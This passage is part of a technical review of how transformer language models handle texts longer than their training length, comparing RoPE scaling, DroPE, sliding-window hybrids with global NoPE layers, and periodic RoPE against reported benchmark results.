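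"Inevitable" is also too strong for the retrieval failure itself. On ∞-Bench, Mistral retrieved every passkey at four times its training length with NTK-aware scaling and with SelfExtend, which both shrink the angles of distant tokens and involved no further training. How much shifted attention damages retrieval therefore depends on the model and on how much the target stands out. The finding also covers only models that have not been fine-tuned on long texts, since Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned YaRN model did retrieve distant passkeys.

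### DroPE: removing the encoding after pretraining

If the slow pairs cause trouble at any speed, a developer could remove the rotation, but models trained without a positional encoding from the start predict worse. Gelberg and colleagues trace this to the beginning of training, when the vectors of all tokens are nearly alike. Without an encoding, all keys are nearly alike too, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly. Averaging similar vectors this way produces similar vectors again, so the next layer has the same problem.

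They proved that, at this stage, a head's preference for any position and the training signal towards such a preference are both at most proportional to the small initial differences between the vectors. RoPE gives tokens at different positions different keys from the first step. The measured signal towards attending to the current or previous token was larger with RoPE in every layer, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

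Their method, DroPE, uses RoPE for most of training and then removes it:

1. Pretrain the model with RoPE as usual.
2. Remove the rotation from every layer.
3. Continue training briefly on texts of the original length, a phase they call recalibration.
4. On longer texts, multiply the attention logits by 1 + c ln s, where s is the length relative to the training length.

The multiplier c counters the crowded softmax, which removing the encoding does not fix. Gelberg and colleagues chose c by minimising perplexity on held-out text of the target length. The method never trains the weights on long texts, but it needs some long text to tune c.

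The first DroPE experiments used models with about 500 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens in segments of 1,024. Removing RoPE for the last 2 billion tokens gave a final perplexity of 21.73, against 21.72 for a model that kept it. Removing it halfway through training gave 22.42, and training without RoPE from the start gave 23.77.

They then hid four needles, each a seven-digit number with a name, in texts of 2,048 tokens, twice the training length. A model had to return the numbers for several names, the number for one name, or all four numbers registered under the same name. These are the success rates over 500 trials:

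| Model | Several names | One name | All numbers for a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| ALiBi | 5.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| NoPE | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| Window hybrid | 5.2% | 25.6% | 20.6% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

The window hybrid combines sliding-window layers with layers that have no positional encoding. DroPE did best on every task but still failed in most trials, even though the texts were only a few pages long. These scores cover only the doubled length, so they don't show how much of the failure comes from length and how much from the small model's weakness. DroPE clearly leads NoPE when the prompt lists several names. When a model has to return all the numbers for one name, the lead is two percentage points,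 which could be chance in 500 trials.

Gelberg and colleagues also recalibrated finished models. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM, trained on 600 billion tokens, regained 95% of its scores on short benchmarks within 5 billion more. After a longer recalibration, it found 74.9% of needles at twice its training length, 55.0% at four times and 52.2% at eight times, far more than with cropping or YaRN.

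On real documents, the advantage is smaller and depends on which tasks are counted. The table gives average scores on LongBench, the collection of long-document tests, with two different selections of tasks. The selected tasks are question answering and summarisation, plus code completion for the smallest model:

| Model | Tasks | Unmodified | NTK-aware | YaRN | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | four selected | 3.7 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 19.4 |
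| SmolLM 360M | all of LongBench | 2.6 | 12.2 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | three selected | 3.1 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | three selected | 20.0 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 26.1 |

DroPE beats YaRN by less than one point over the whole benchmark. The results for the two larger models cover only three tasks, so DroPE's leads there might also shrink on the full set of tasks.

Recalibration also takes more compute than the phrase "without long-context fine-tuning" suggests. Gelberg and colleagues recalibrated Llama-2 and the larger SmolLM on 20 billion tokens each, while Lu and colleagues extended the same Llama-2 model to 32,000 tokens by training on 1 billion. A token in a 32,000-token text takes up to eight times as much attention computation as one in a 4,096-token text, so recalibration probably still took more compute. High learning rates shorten recalibration but made training unstable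 until Gelberg's team also normalised the queries and keys. DroPE adds the least compute when developers plan for it before pretraining, because recalibration can then replace the last part of the normal training run, as it did in the 500-million-parameter model.

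## 2024–2026: sliding windows built in during training

DroPE removes RoPE from a trained model, but every layer still attends to the whole text. Developers of open models more often design the layers before training so that most use RoPE and attend only to a short window, while a few global layers attend to the whole text. In some models, the global layers have no positional encoding.

Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 follow this design and keep RoPE in their global layers. Olmo 3's window is 4,096 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 use much shorter windows of 128 tokens, according to Liu, He and Qiu (2026) in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*.

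*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) also traces a change in the positional encoding of the global layers. Google's Gemma 2 used RoPE there, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used p-RoPE, which leaves some coordinate pairs unrotated, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2026) uses no encoding. Meta's iRoPE scheme, introduced with Llama 4, uses RoPE in only some layers, and Raschka lists SmolLM3, Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity and Sarvam 105B as other models that drop the encoding selectively.

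Window layers save memory, but the size of the window has little effect on how much. A 32-layer model processing 128,000 tokens with full attention in every layer holds 4.1 million entries in its KV cache. If three of every four layers use sliding windows instead, the cache shrinks to 1.12 million entries with 4,096-token windows and 1.03 million with 128-token windows, because the eight remaining global layers account for nearly all of it. The main argument for very short windows is their effect on training.

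### What the global layers have to do

In *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with sliding windows in every layer, a method they called SWAT. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, so that a token leaving the window does not change the weights of the others. They combined RoPE with a version of ALiBi in which half the heads favour recent tokens and half favour older ones.

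At 760 million parameters, the best SWAT model averaged 51.9% on eight short benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for an ordinary transformer. It used only the usual ALiBi preference for recent tokens, and the mixed version scored 51.0%. These scores show that training with a window need not hurt a model on short texts. The benchmarks do not test whether the model can use long texts, and information in a SWAT model still has to move through the text one window at a time.

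A global layer removes this limit because it can reach any token directly. In a model with only window layers, length is guaranteed not to affect predictions once the text exceeds the receptive field. A hybrid loses this guarantee because every prediction can depend on the whole text, so whether it generalises to longer texts depends on its global layers.

Long texts cause few problems in the window layers themselves, because the window keeps the distances between tokens and the number of tokens in the softmax within the training range. These layers also learn during training to work without the first tokens, which leave the window early in each text.

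Global layers can attend to the first tokens of a text. If they use RoPE, they still encounter unseen distances on longer texts, which is why Google and the developers of Olmo 3 rescaled positions in those layers alone. If they use no positional encoding, their attention logits have no distance term. The softmax still spreads attention over more tokens as the text grows, which developers can counter with log-scaled attention.

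### A division of labour between layers

Researchers at Cohere arrived at this design by studying where trained models put their attention. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models on 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on a mix of 8,192-token and 65,536-token sequences. They placed a needle halfway through a long text and measured how much attention the question and answer tokens gave to the needle, the first ten tokens, the question and answer themselves, and everything else.

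Yang and colleagues compared RoPE, NoPE and a model that alternated between the two from layer to layer. In the alternating model, the NoPE layers attended strongly to the needle and the first tokens. The RoPE layers gave the needle almost no attention and concentrated on recent text, more than the pure RoPE model's layers did. The layers specialised in this way without being trained to. Barbero and colleagues had found a similar split between individual heads in Gemma, where some attend by position and others by meaning.

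Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the alternating model with different RoPE bases. These are the needle scores, out of 10, for texts of 128,000 tokens, about twice the longest fine-tuning sequence:

| Model | Needle score |
|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer, base 2 million | 7.40 |
| Alternating, base 10,000 | 8.04 |
| Alternating, base 100,000 | 7.46 |
| Alternating, base 2 million | 7.02 |
| Alternating, base 4 million | 6.20 |
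| Alternating, base 10,000, RoPE layers limited to 8,192 tokens | 9.56 |

Raising the base hurt performance here, although it usually helps a pure RoPE model with long texts. As the base rose from 10,000 to 4 million, the RoPE layers' attention to the question and answer fell from 0.314 to 0.223, and the NoPE layers' attention to the needle fell from 0.077 to 0.037. Yang and colleagues conclude that RoPE layers with a longer reach bring in irrelevant text, which makes retrieval harder for the NoPE layers. A window prevents this, and it produced the best score even though they added it only for fine-tuning.

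They also tested QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before the dot product to keep training stable. The models with QK-Norm and plain RoPE did about equally well on short benchmarks, but at 65,000 tokens the QK-Norm model scored 7.93 and the RoPE model 9.82. The QK-Norm model spread its attention more evenly and gave less of it to the first tokens. This fits Veličković and colleagues' result that a head with a small gap between its logits can't keep its attention focused in a long text. DroPE's recalibration used the same kind of normalisation, which may have made those models worse at retrieval.

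The final design, RNoPE-SWA, has three RoPE layers with a window of 4,096 tokens before each global NoPE layer. Yang and colleagues also tried ratios of 1:1 and 7:1 and judged 3:1 the best balance of quality and computation. They trained models with this design on up to 5 trillion tokens and report that these beat models with full attention and rescaled RoPE by a large margin.

Because fine-tuning included long sequences, these results reflect both context extension and length generalisation. Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues aimed at length generalisation alone in *SWAN*. They also mixed RoPE window layers with global NoPE layers, and scaled the attention scores at inference according to text length. They report strong results well past the training length without training on long texts.

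The design does not guarantee good retrieval. In Gelberg and colleagues' small models, a hybrid of this kind found a single needle past the training length less often than a model with no positional encoding (NoPE) in any layer.

### Shorter windows and better recall

A shorter window makes a model rely more on its other layers during training. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025) showed this in models that alternate window layers with xLSTM layers, which are recurrent and compress all the preceding tokens into a fixed-size memory. The main models had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens, with windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

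The model with the longest window had the best perplexity, at 2.52 compared with 2.55 for the shortest, but shorter windows did better on needle tests. Averaged over all lengths and tasks, the model with a 128-token window scored about 34%, compared with about 18% for the one with a 2,048-token window. At 131,000 tokens, the models with short windows still found about 30% of single needles, while the one with the longest window found almost none.

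Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to how window length affects what the recurrent layers learn. Most of the information that helps predict the next token lies within the last 2,048 tokens, and window attention retrieves it more precisely than a compressed memory can. The recurrent layers therefore get little training in storing information when the window is long. A 128-token window leaves out many useful tokens, so the recurrent layers have to learn to store them.

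Very short windows have a cost, because even the prompts of short benchmarks often exceed 128 tokens. Extending the window after training is no solution, since a RoPE model collapses when its window grows beyond the one it trained with. Cabannes and colleagues instead drew a window of either 128 or 2,048 tokens at random for each training batch, and used only the longer one for the last 10% of training. They tested the resulting model with 2,048 tokens:

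| Test (1.4 billion parameters) | Window of 128 | Random window | Window of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on code | 2.55 | 2.50 | 2.52 |
| Average of short benchmarks | 39.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| LongBench | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| BABILong (reasoning over facts scattered through books) | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.3 |

On needle tests, random windows were about as good as a fixed window of 128. The method also worked in a model with 7 billion parameters, with the short window drawn 75% of the time. Random windowing resembles dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the rest cannot rely on them.

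The advantage of random windows was less consistent when Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, replaced the xLSTM layers. Random windows improved needle retrieval from 28.8% to 40.9%, but a fixed window of 2,048 was better on LongBench and BABILong.

There is also less evidence about hybrids with global attention layers. Cabannes and colleagues found that longer windows made these models worse at retrieval too, but they tested them only on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, no longer than their training sequences. The result shows that short windows help a global layer learn to retrieve, but not what happens beyond the training length.

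### How window layers tell global layers about distance

A global NoPE layer has no distance term in its formula, but good prediction requires some information about which tokens are near. Dawes and colleagues explain how the window layers can provide it.

Suppose that a window layer spreads its attention evenly, as it roughly does before training, and that the vectors it averages are unrelated. Two tokens d places apart average almost the same set of W vectors if d is small. They share W − d of them, so the cosine similarity of their outputs is

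$$c_{\text{window}}(d) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{W}\right).$$

In a global layer, the token at position i, counting from zero, averages all i + 1 tokens so far. The token d places earlier averages i − d + 1 of the same ones, so the similarity is

$$c_{\text{global}}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{i-d+1}{i+1}} .$$

These are the values for a window of 128 tokens and for a global layer at two positions:

| Distance | Window of 128, any position | Global layer, position 1,000 | Global layer, position 100,000 |
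|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.968 | 0.9997 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.9994 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.9975 |

After a sliding-window layer, nearby tokens have similar vectors and distant ones do not, and this pattern is the same anywhere in the text. After a global layer, the differences are small and shrink as the text gets longer.

The pattern then has to persist through the rest of the network and reach the logits of the next global layer. Dawes and colleagues showed mathematically that a wide feedforward network with random weights preserves the order, so that more similar inputs give more similar outputs. This may not hold for trained networks, so the researchers measured the effect of each component. Window layers increased the contrast between near and far the most, feedforward networks reduced it, and a complete block left it almost unchanged.

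In the global layer, the average logit at distance d is

$$\ell(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[x_i^{\top} M\, x_{i-d}\right], \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^{\top} W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where x is a token's vector and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If M gives high scores to pairs of similar vectors, nearby tokens get higher logits, and the global layer has learned a preference for recent tokens without an encoding. Before training, M is random and no such preference exists. Dawes and colleagues found that it appeared early in training, at every depth, in models with up to 350 million parameters that alternated window and global layers.

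Smaller windows gave a sharper contrast and a lower validation loss, despite requiring less computation. Models with large windows failed to train when the window layers also had no encoding. The contrast also appeared on texts of random tokens, so it does not come only from the tendency of nearby words to be related. On these texts, however, the preference reached the logits less consistently. Replacing the windows with Kimi K3's linear attention gave the same pattern.

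This explanation fits an earlier result from the SWAN team, which Dawes and colleagues report. Puvvada and colleagues trained small predictors, called probes, to read a token's absolute position from its vector. The probes succeeded in models with NoPE in every layer and failed in hybrids. In Dong and colleagues' NoPE model, such position signals drifted on inputs longer than the training length, so a hybrid without them may avoid that problem.

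Dawes and colleagues measured all of this within the training length of 8,192 tokens, so its importance for longer texts is still a hypothesis. In the simplified case, the similarity also falls to zero at distance W and stays there. The signal from a single window layer would therefore help a global layer favour recent tokens, but not tell a token 10,000 places back from one 20,000 places back.

### From 4,000 tokens to 64,000

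Liu, He and Qiu tested which parts of the hybrid design matter past the training length. They trained models with 376 million to 3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,000. Their hybrids had three window layers, with a window of 128 tokens, for every global layer. These are the RULER scores of the 1-billion-parameter models, without any training on longer texts:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
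|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, full attention | 37.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| with NTK-aware scaling | 39.3 | 29.7 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Window layers and global RoPE layers | 34.8 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Window layers and global NoPE layers | 44.8 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| with log-scaled attention in the global layers | 44.8 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 35.1 |

Adding windows to three quarters of the layers helped little while the global layers kept RoPE. Removing RoPE from those layers raised the score at 16,000 tokens from 3.3 to 29.5, and adding log-scaled attention then raised the score at 64,000 tokens from 9.9 to 35.1. Both changes were needed at the longest lengths. Removing RoPE addresses the unseen distances that remain in global layers, and log-scaled attention addresses a softmax spread over more tokens.

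A window also worked when added after training. One model was trained with full attention in every layer, using RoPE in three quarters of the layers and no positional encoding in the rest. It scored 0.2 at 16,000 tokens. Limiting its RoPE layers to the most recent 4,000 tokens raised the score to 39.5.

An imposed window had broken Llama-2, whose heads depend on the first tokens. The attention patterns that Yang and colleagues measured suggest why their model, which alternates RoPE and NoPE layers, tolerated one. Its RoPE layers gave the first tokens only modest attention, and the attention sink was in the NoPE layers, which keep those tokens in view.

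Liu and colleagues also found only partial support for the idea that global layers do the retrieving. NoPE heads had the sought token among their 64 highest attention weights more often than RoPE heads, but they also spread their attention more widely. Adding random noise to the NoPE heads reduced long-context scores less than adding it to the RoPE heads. A ratio of three RoPE heads to one NoPE head worked best in most cases. They suggest that a few NoPE heads locate information roughly and the other heads filter out the noise.

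### What happens after training on longer texts

Next, Liu and colleagues trained the same models on another 5 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,000. For comparison, they used hybrids whose windows they had replaced with linear attention. Linear attention drops the softmax, which allows a layer to keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. They tested two versions, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. These are RULER scores for the 1-billion-parameter hybrids, all with global NoPE layers:

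| Other layers | 32,000 tokens, before long training | 64,000, before | 32,000, after | 64,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 128 | 40.9 | 35.1 | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| Gated linear attention | 4.3 | 2.3 | 44.3 | 41.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 11.1 | 9.4 | 41.8 | 28.6 |

The scores before long training include log-scaled attention. Without it, the window hybrid scored 13.0 and 9.9, so long training improved the model, but by less than log scaling, a multiplier that requires no training. Long training moved the linear-attention hybrids from far behind the window hybrid to ahead of it. At 3 billion parameters the window hybrid was closer to Gated DeltaNet, scoring 41.2 against 44.3 at 32,000 tokens. The reversal was also weaker in models that combined both kinds of attention within each layer.

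Liu and colleagues attribute the weak result to the window layers. After long training, the window hybrid's loss had dropped a lot at early positions but only slightly at later ones. The matrices that produce queries and keys had changed much more in the window layers than in the global ones. Training had therefore mostly improved layers that can't attend beyond 128 tokens.

They found two remedies. One was to widen the window for the long training, and 2,048 tokens worked best in both model sizes they tried. The wider window contains distances that did not occur in the first stage, which requires slower rotation, so they raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to about 50 million. The other remedy was to train with Fang and colleagues' loss, which gives more weight to tokens that benefit from distant text. With both, the window hybrid became competitive with the Gated DeltaNet hybrid.

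The best window length depends on the stage of training. Liu and colleagues found, as Cabannes and colleagues had, that shorter windows gave better results on longer texts when models trained on 4,000-token sequences. When the models trained on 32,000-token sequences, longer windows gave better results. Cabannes and colleagues saw the benefit of short windows even with 16,000-token sequences, but their models had trained at that length from the start, while Liu and colleagues' models had only a short second stage to adapt.

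### Sliding-window linear attention

The linear-attention hybrids also had trouble past their training length, even though they have no positional encoding in any layer. In gated linear attention, the model multiplies its stored summary by gates, numbers between 0 and 1, at each new token. The contribution of a token d places back has therefore been multiplied by d gates. The product of these gates acts like a distance penalty that depends on the text, and beyond the training length it includes more gates than it did in training.

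Liu and colleagues limited the distance with a window. The linear layers process the text in overlapping blocks of 4,096 tokens that start 1,024 tokens apart, and keep only the last 1,024 outputs from each block after the first. Each of these outputs depends on the most recent 3,073 to 4,096 tokens within that layer. The global layers still cover the whole text. The linear layers need extra computation because they process most tokens four times.

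They tested 776-million-parameter models, trained only on 4,000-token sequences, on three RULER tasks. The easiest hides a number in repeated filler, the next hides it in essays, and the hardest hides a long random identifier in essays. These are the success rates at 64,000 tokens:

| Model | Number in filler | Number in essays | Identifier in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention hybrid | 0% | 0% | 0% |
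| with log-scaled global attention | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| with a window on the linear layers | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| with both | 100% | 59% | 64% |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| with log-scaled global attention | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| with a window on the linear layers | 99% | 53% | 31% |
| with both | 100% | 90% | 53% |

The paper's headline result, 100% accuracy at 16 times the training length, is for the easiest task, which the Gated DeltaNet hybrid solved 99% of the time with no changes. The harder tasks are better evidence. On those tasks, log-scaled attention had no effect on its own but helped a great deal once the window had removed the unseen distances. The benefit was smaller when Liu and colleagues put all the linear layers at the bottom of the network instead of mixing them with the global ones.

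### Periodic RoPE and unseen angles

Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, argue that window layers need a different encoding. In ordinary RoPE, a token's rotation angle grows with its index, so texts longer than those in training produce new angles. Their periodic RoPE restarts the count every W tokens, so token t gets the angles for position t mod W and only W sets of angles occur.

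Restarting the position count every W tokens creates an error at each boundary. When a boundary falls between a query and an earlier key, their distance d becomes d − W. With W = 256, a key 160 places back across a boundary is rotated as if it were 96 places ahead. Harmonic periodic RoPE avoids this by choosing rotation speeds at which every pair of coordinates completes a whole number of turns in W tokens, so d and d − W give the same rotation.

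They tested the encodings in a small eight-layer model with six window layers and two global NoPE layers, trained on sequences of 768 tokens. These are the results at 16,000 tokens, where the passkey test asks the model to pick the right number out of eight, so that guessing gives 12.5%:

| Encoding in the window layers | Perplexity, held-out text | Perplexity, a novel | Passkeys, English |
|---|---|---|---|
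| RoPE | 62.9 | 390 | 13% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 20.7 | 421 | up to 22% |
| Periodic RoPE | 8.07 | 118 | 99% |
| Harmonic periodic RoPE | 7.15 | 113 | 100% |

Rotation angles unseen in training cannot alone explain this large difference. Huo and Li's derivation shows that RoPE's score depends only on the distance between query and key. With a 256-token window and 768-token training sequences, every distance inside the window occurred throughout training.

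Plain periodic RoPE makes the puzzle harder. It rotates at the same speeds as ordinary RoPE and adds errors at the boundaries, so by this reasoning it should do slightly worse. Liu and colleagues' results point the same way. The perplexity of their hybrids, which used ordinary RoPE in windows of 128 tokens, kept falling up to 32,000 tokens, eight times the training length.

Something else must therefore have gone wrong in the RoPE model. The global layers could have amplified small differences between the trained models, or rounding errors in the rotation could have grown with the index. Software that failed to enforce the window at inference would also produce this result, because it would let distances beyond 256 tokens affect the logits. The YaRN result hints that some distances did not occur in training. Slowing the rotation should only harm a layer that was trained on all its distances,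 yet it reduced perplexity on the held-out text by two thirds. But YaRN also sharpens attention, which could explain the improvement.

A test by Huo and Li could narrow this down. They froze the queries and keys of trained window layers, shifted all positions by the same number of tokens and measured how much the logits changed. The largest change was about 21 with periodic RoPE and about one millionth with harmonic periodic RoPE. They did not report the result for ordinary RoPE. A change larger than rounding error there would show a fault in the window layers, while no change would make the global layers the more likely cause.
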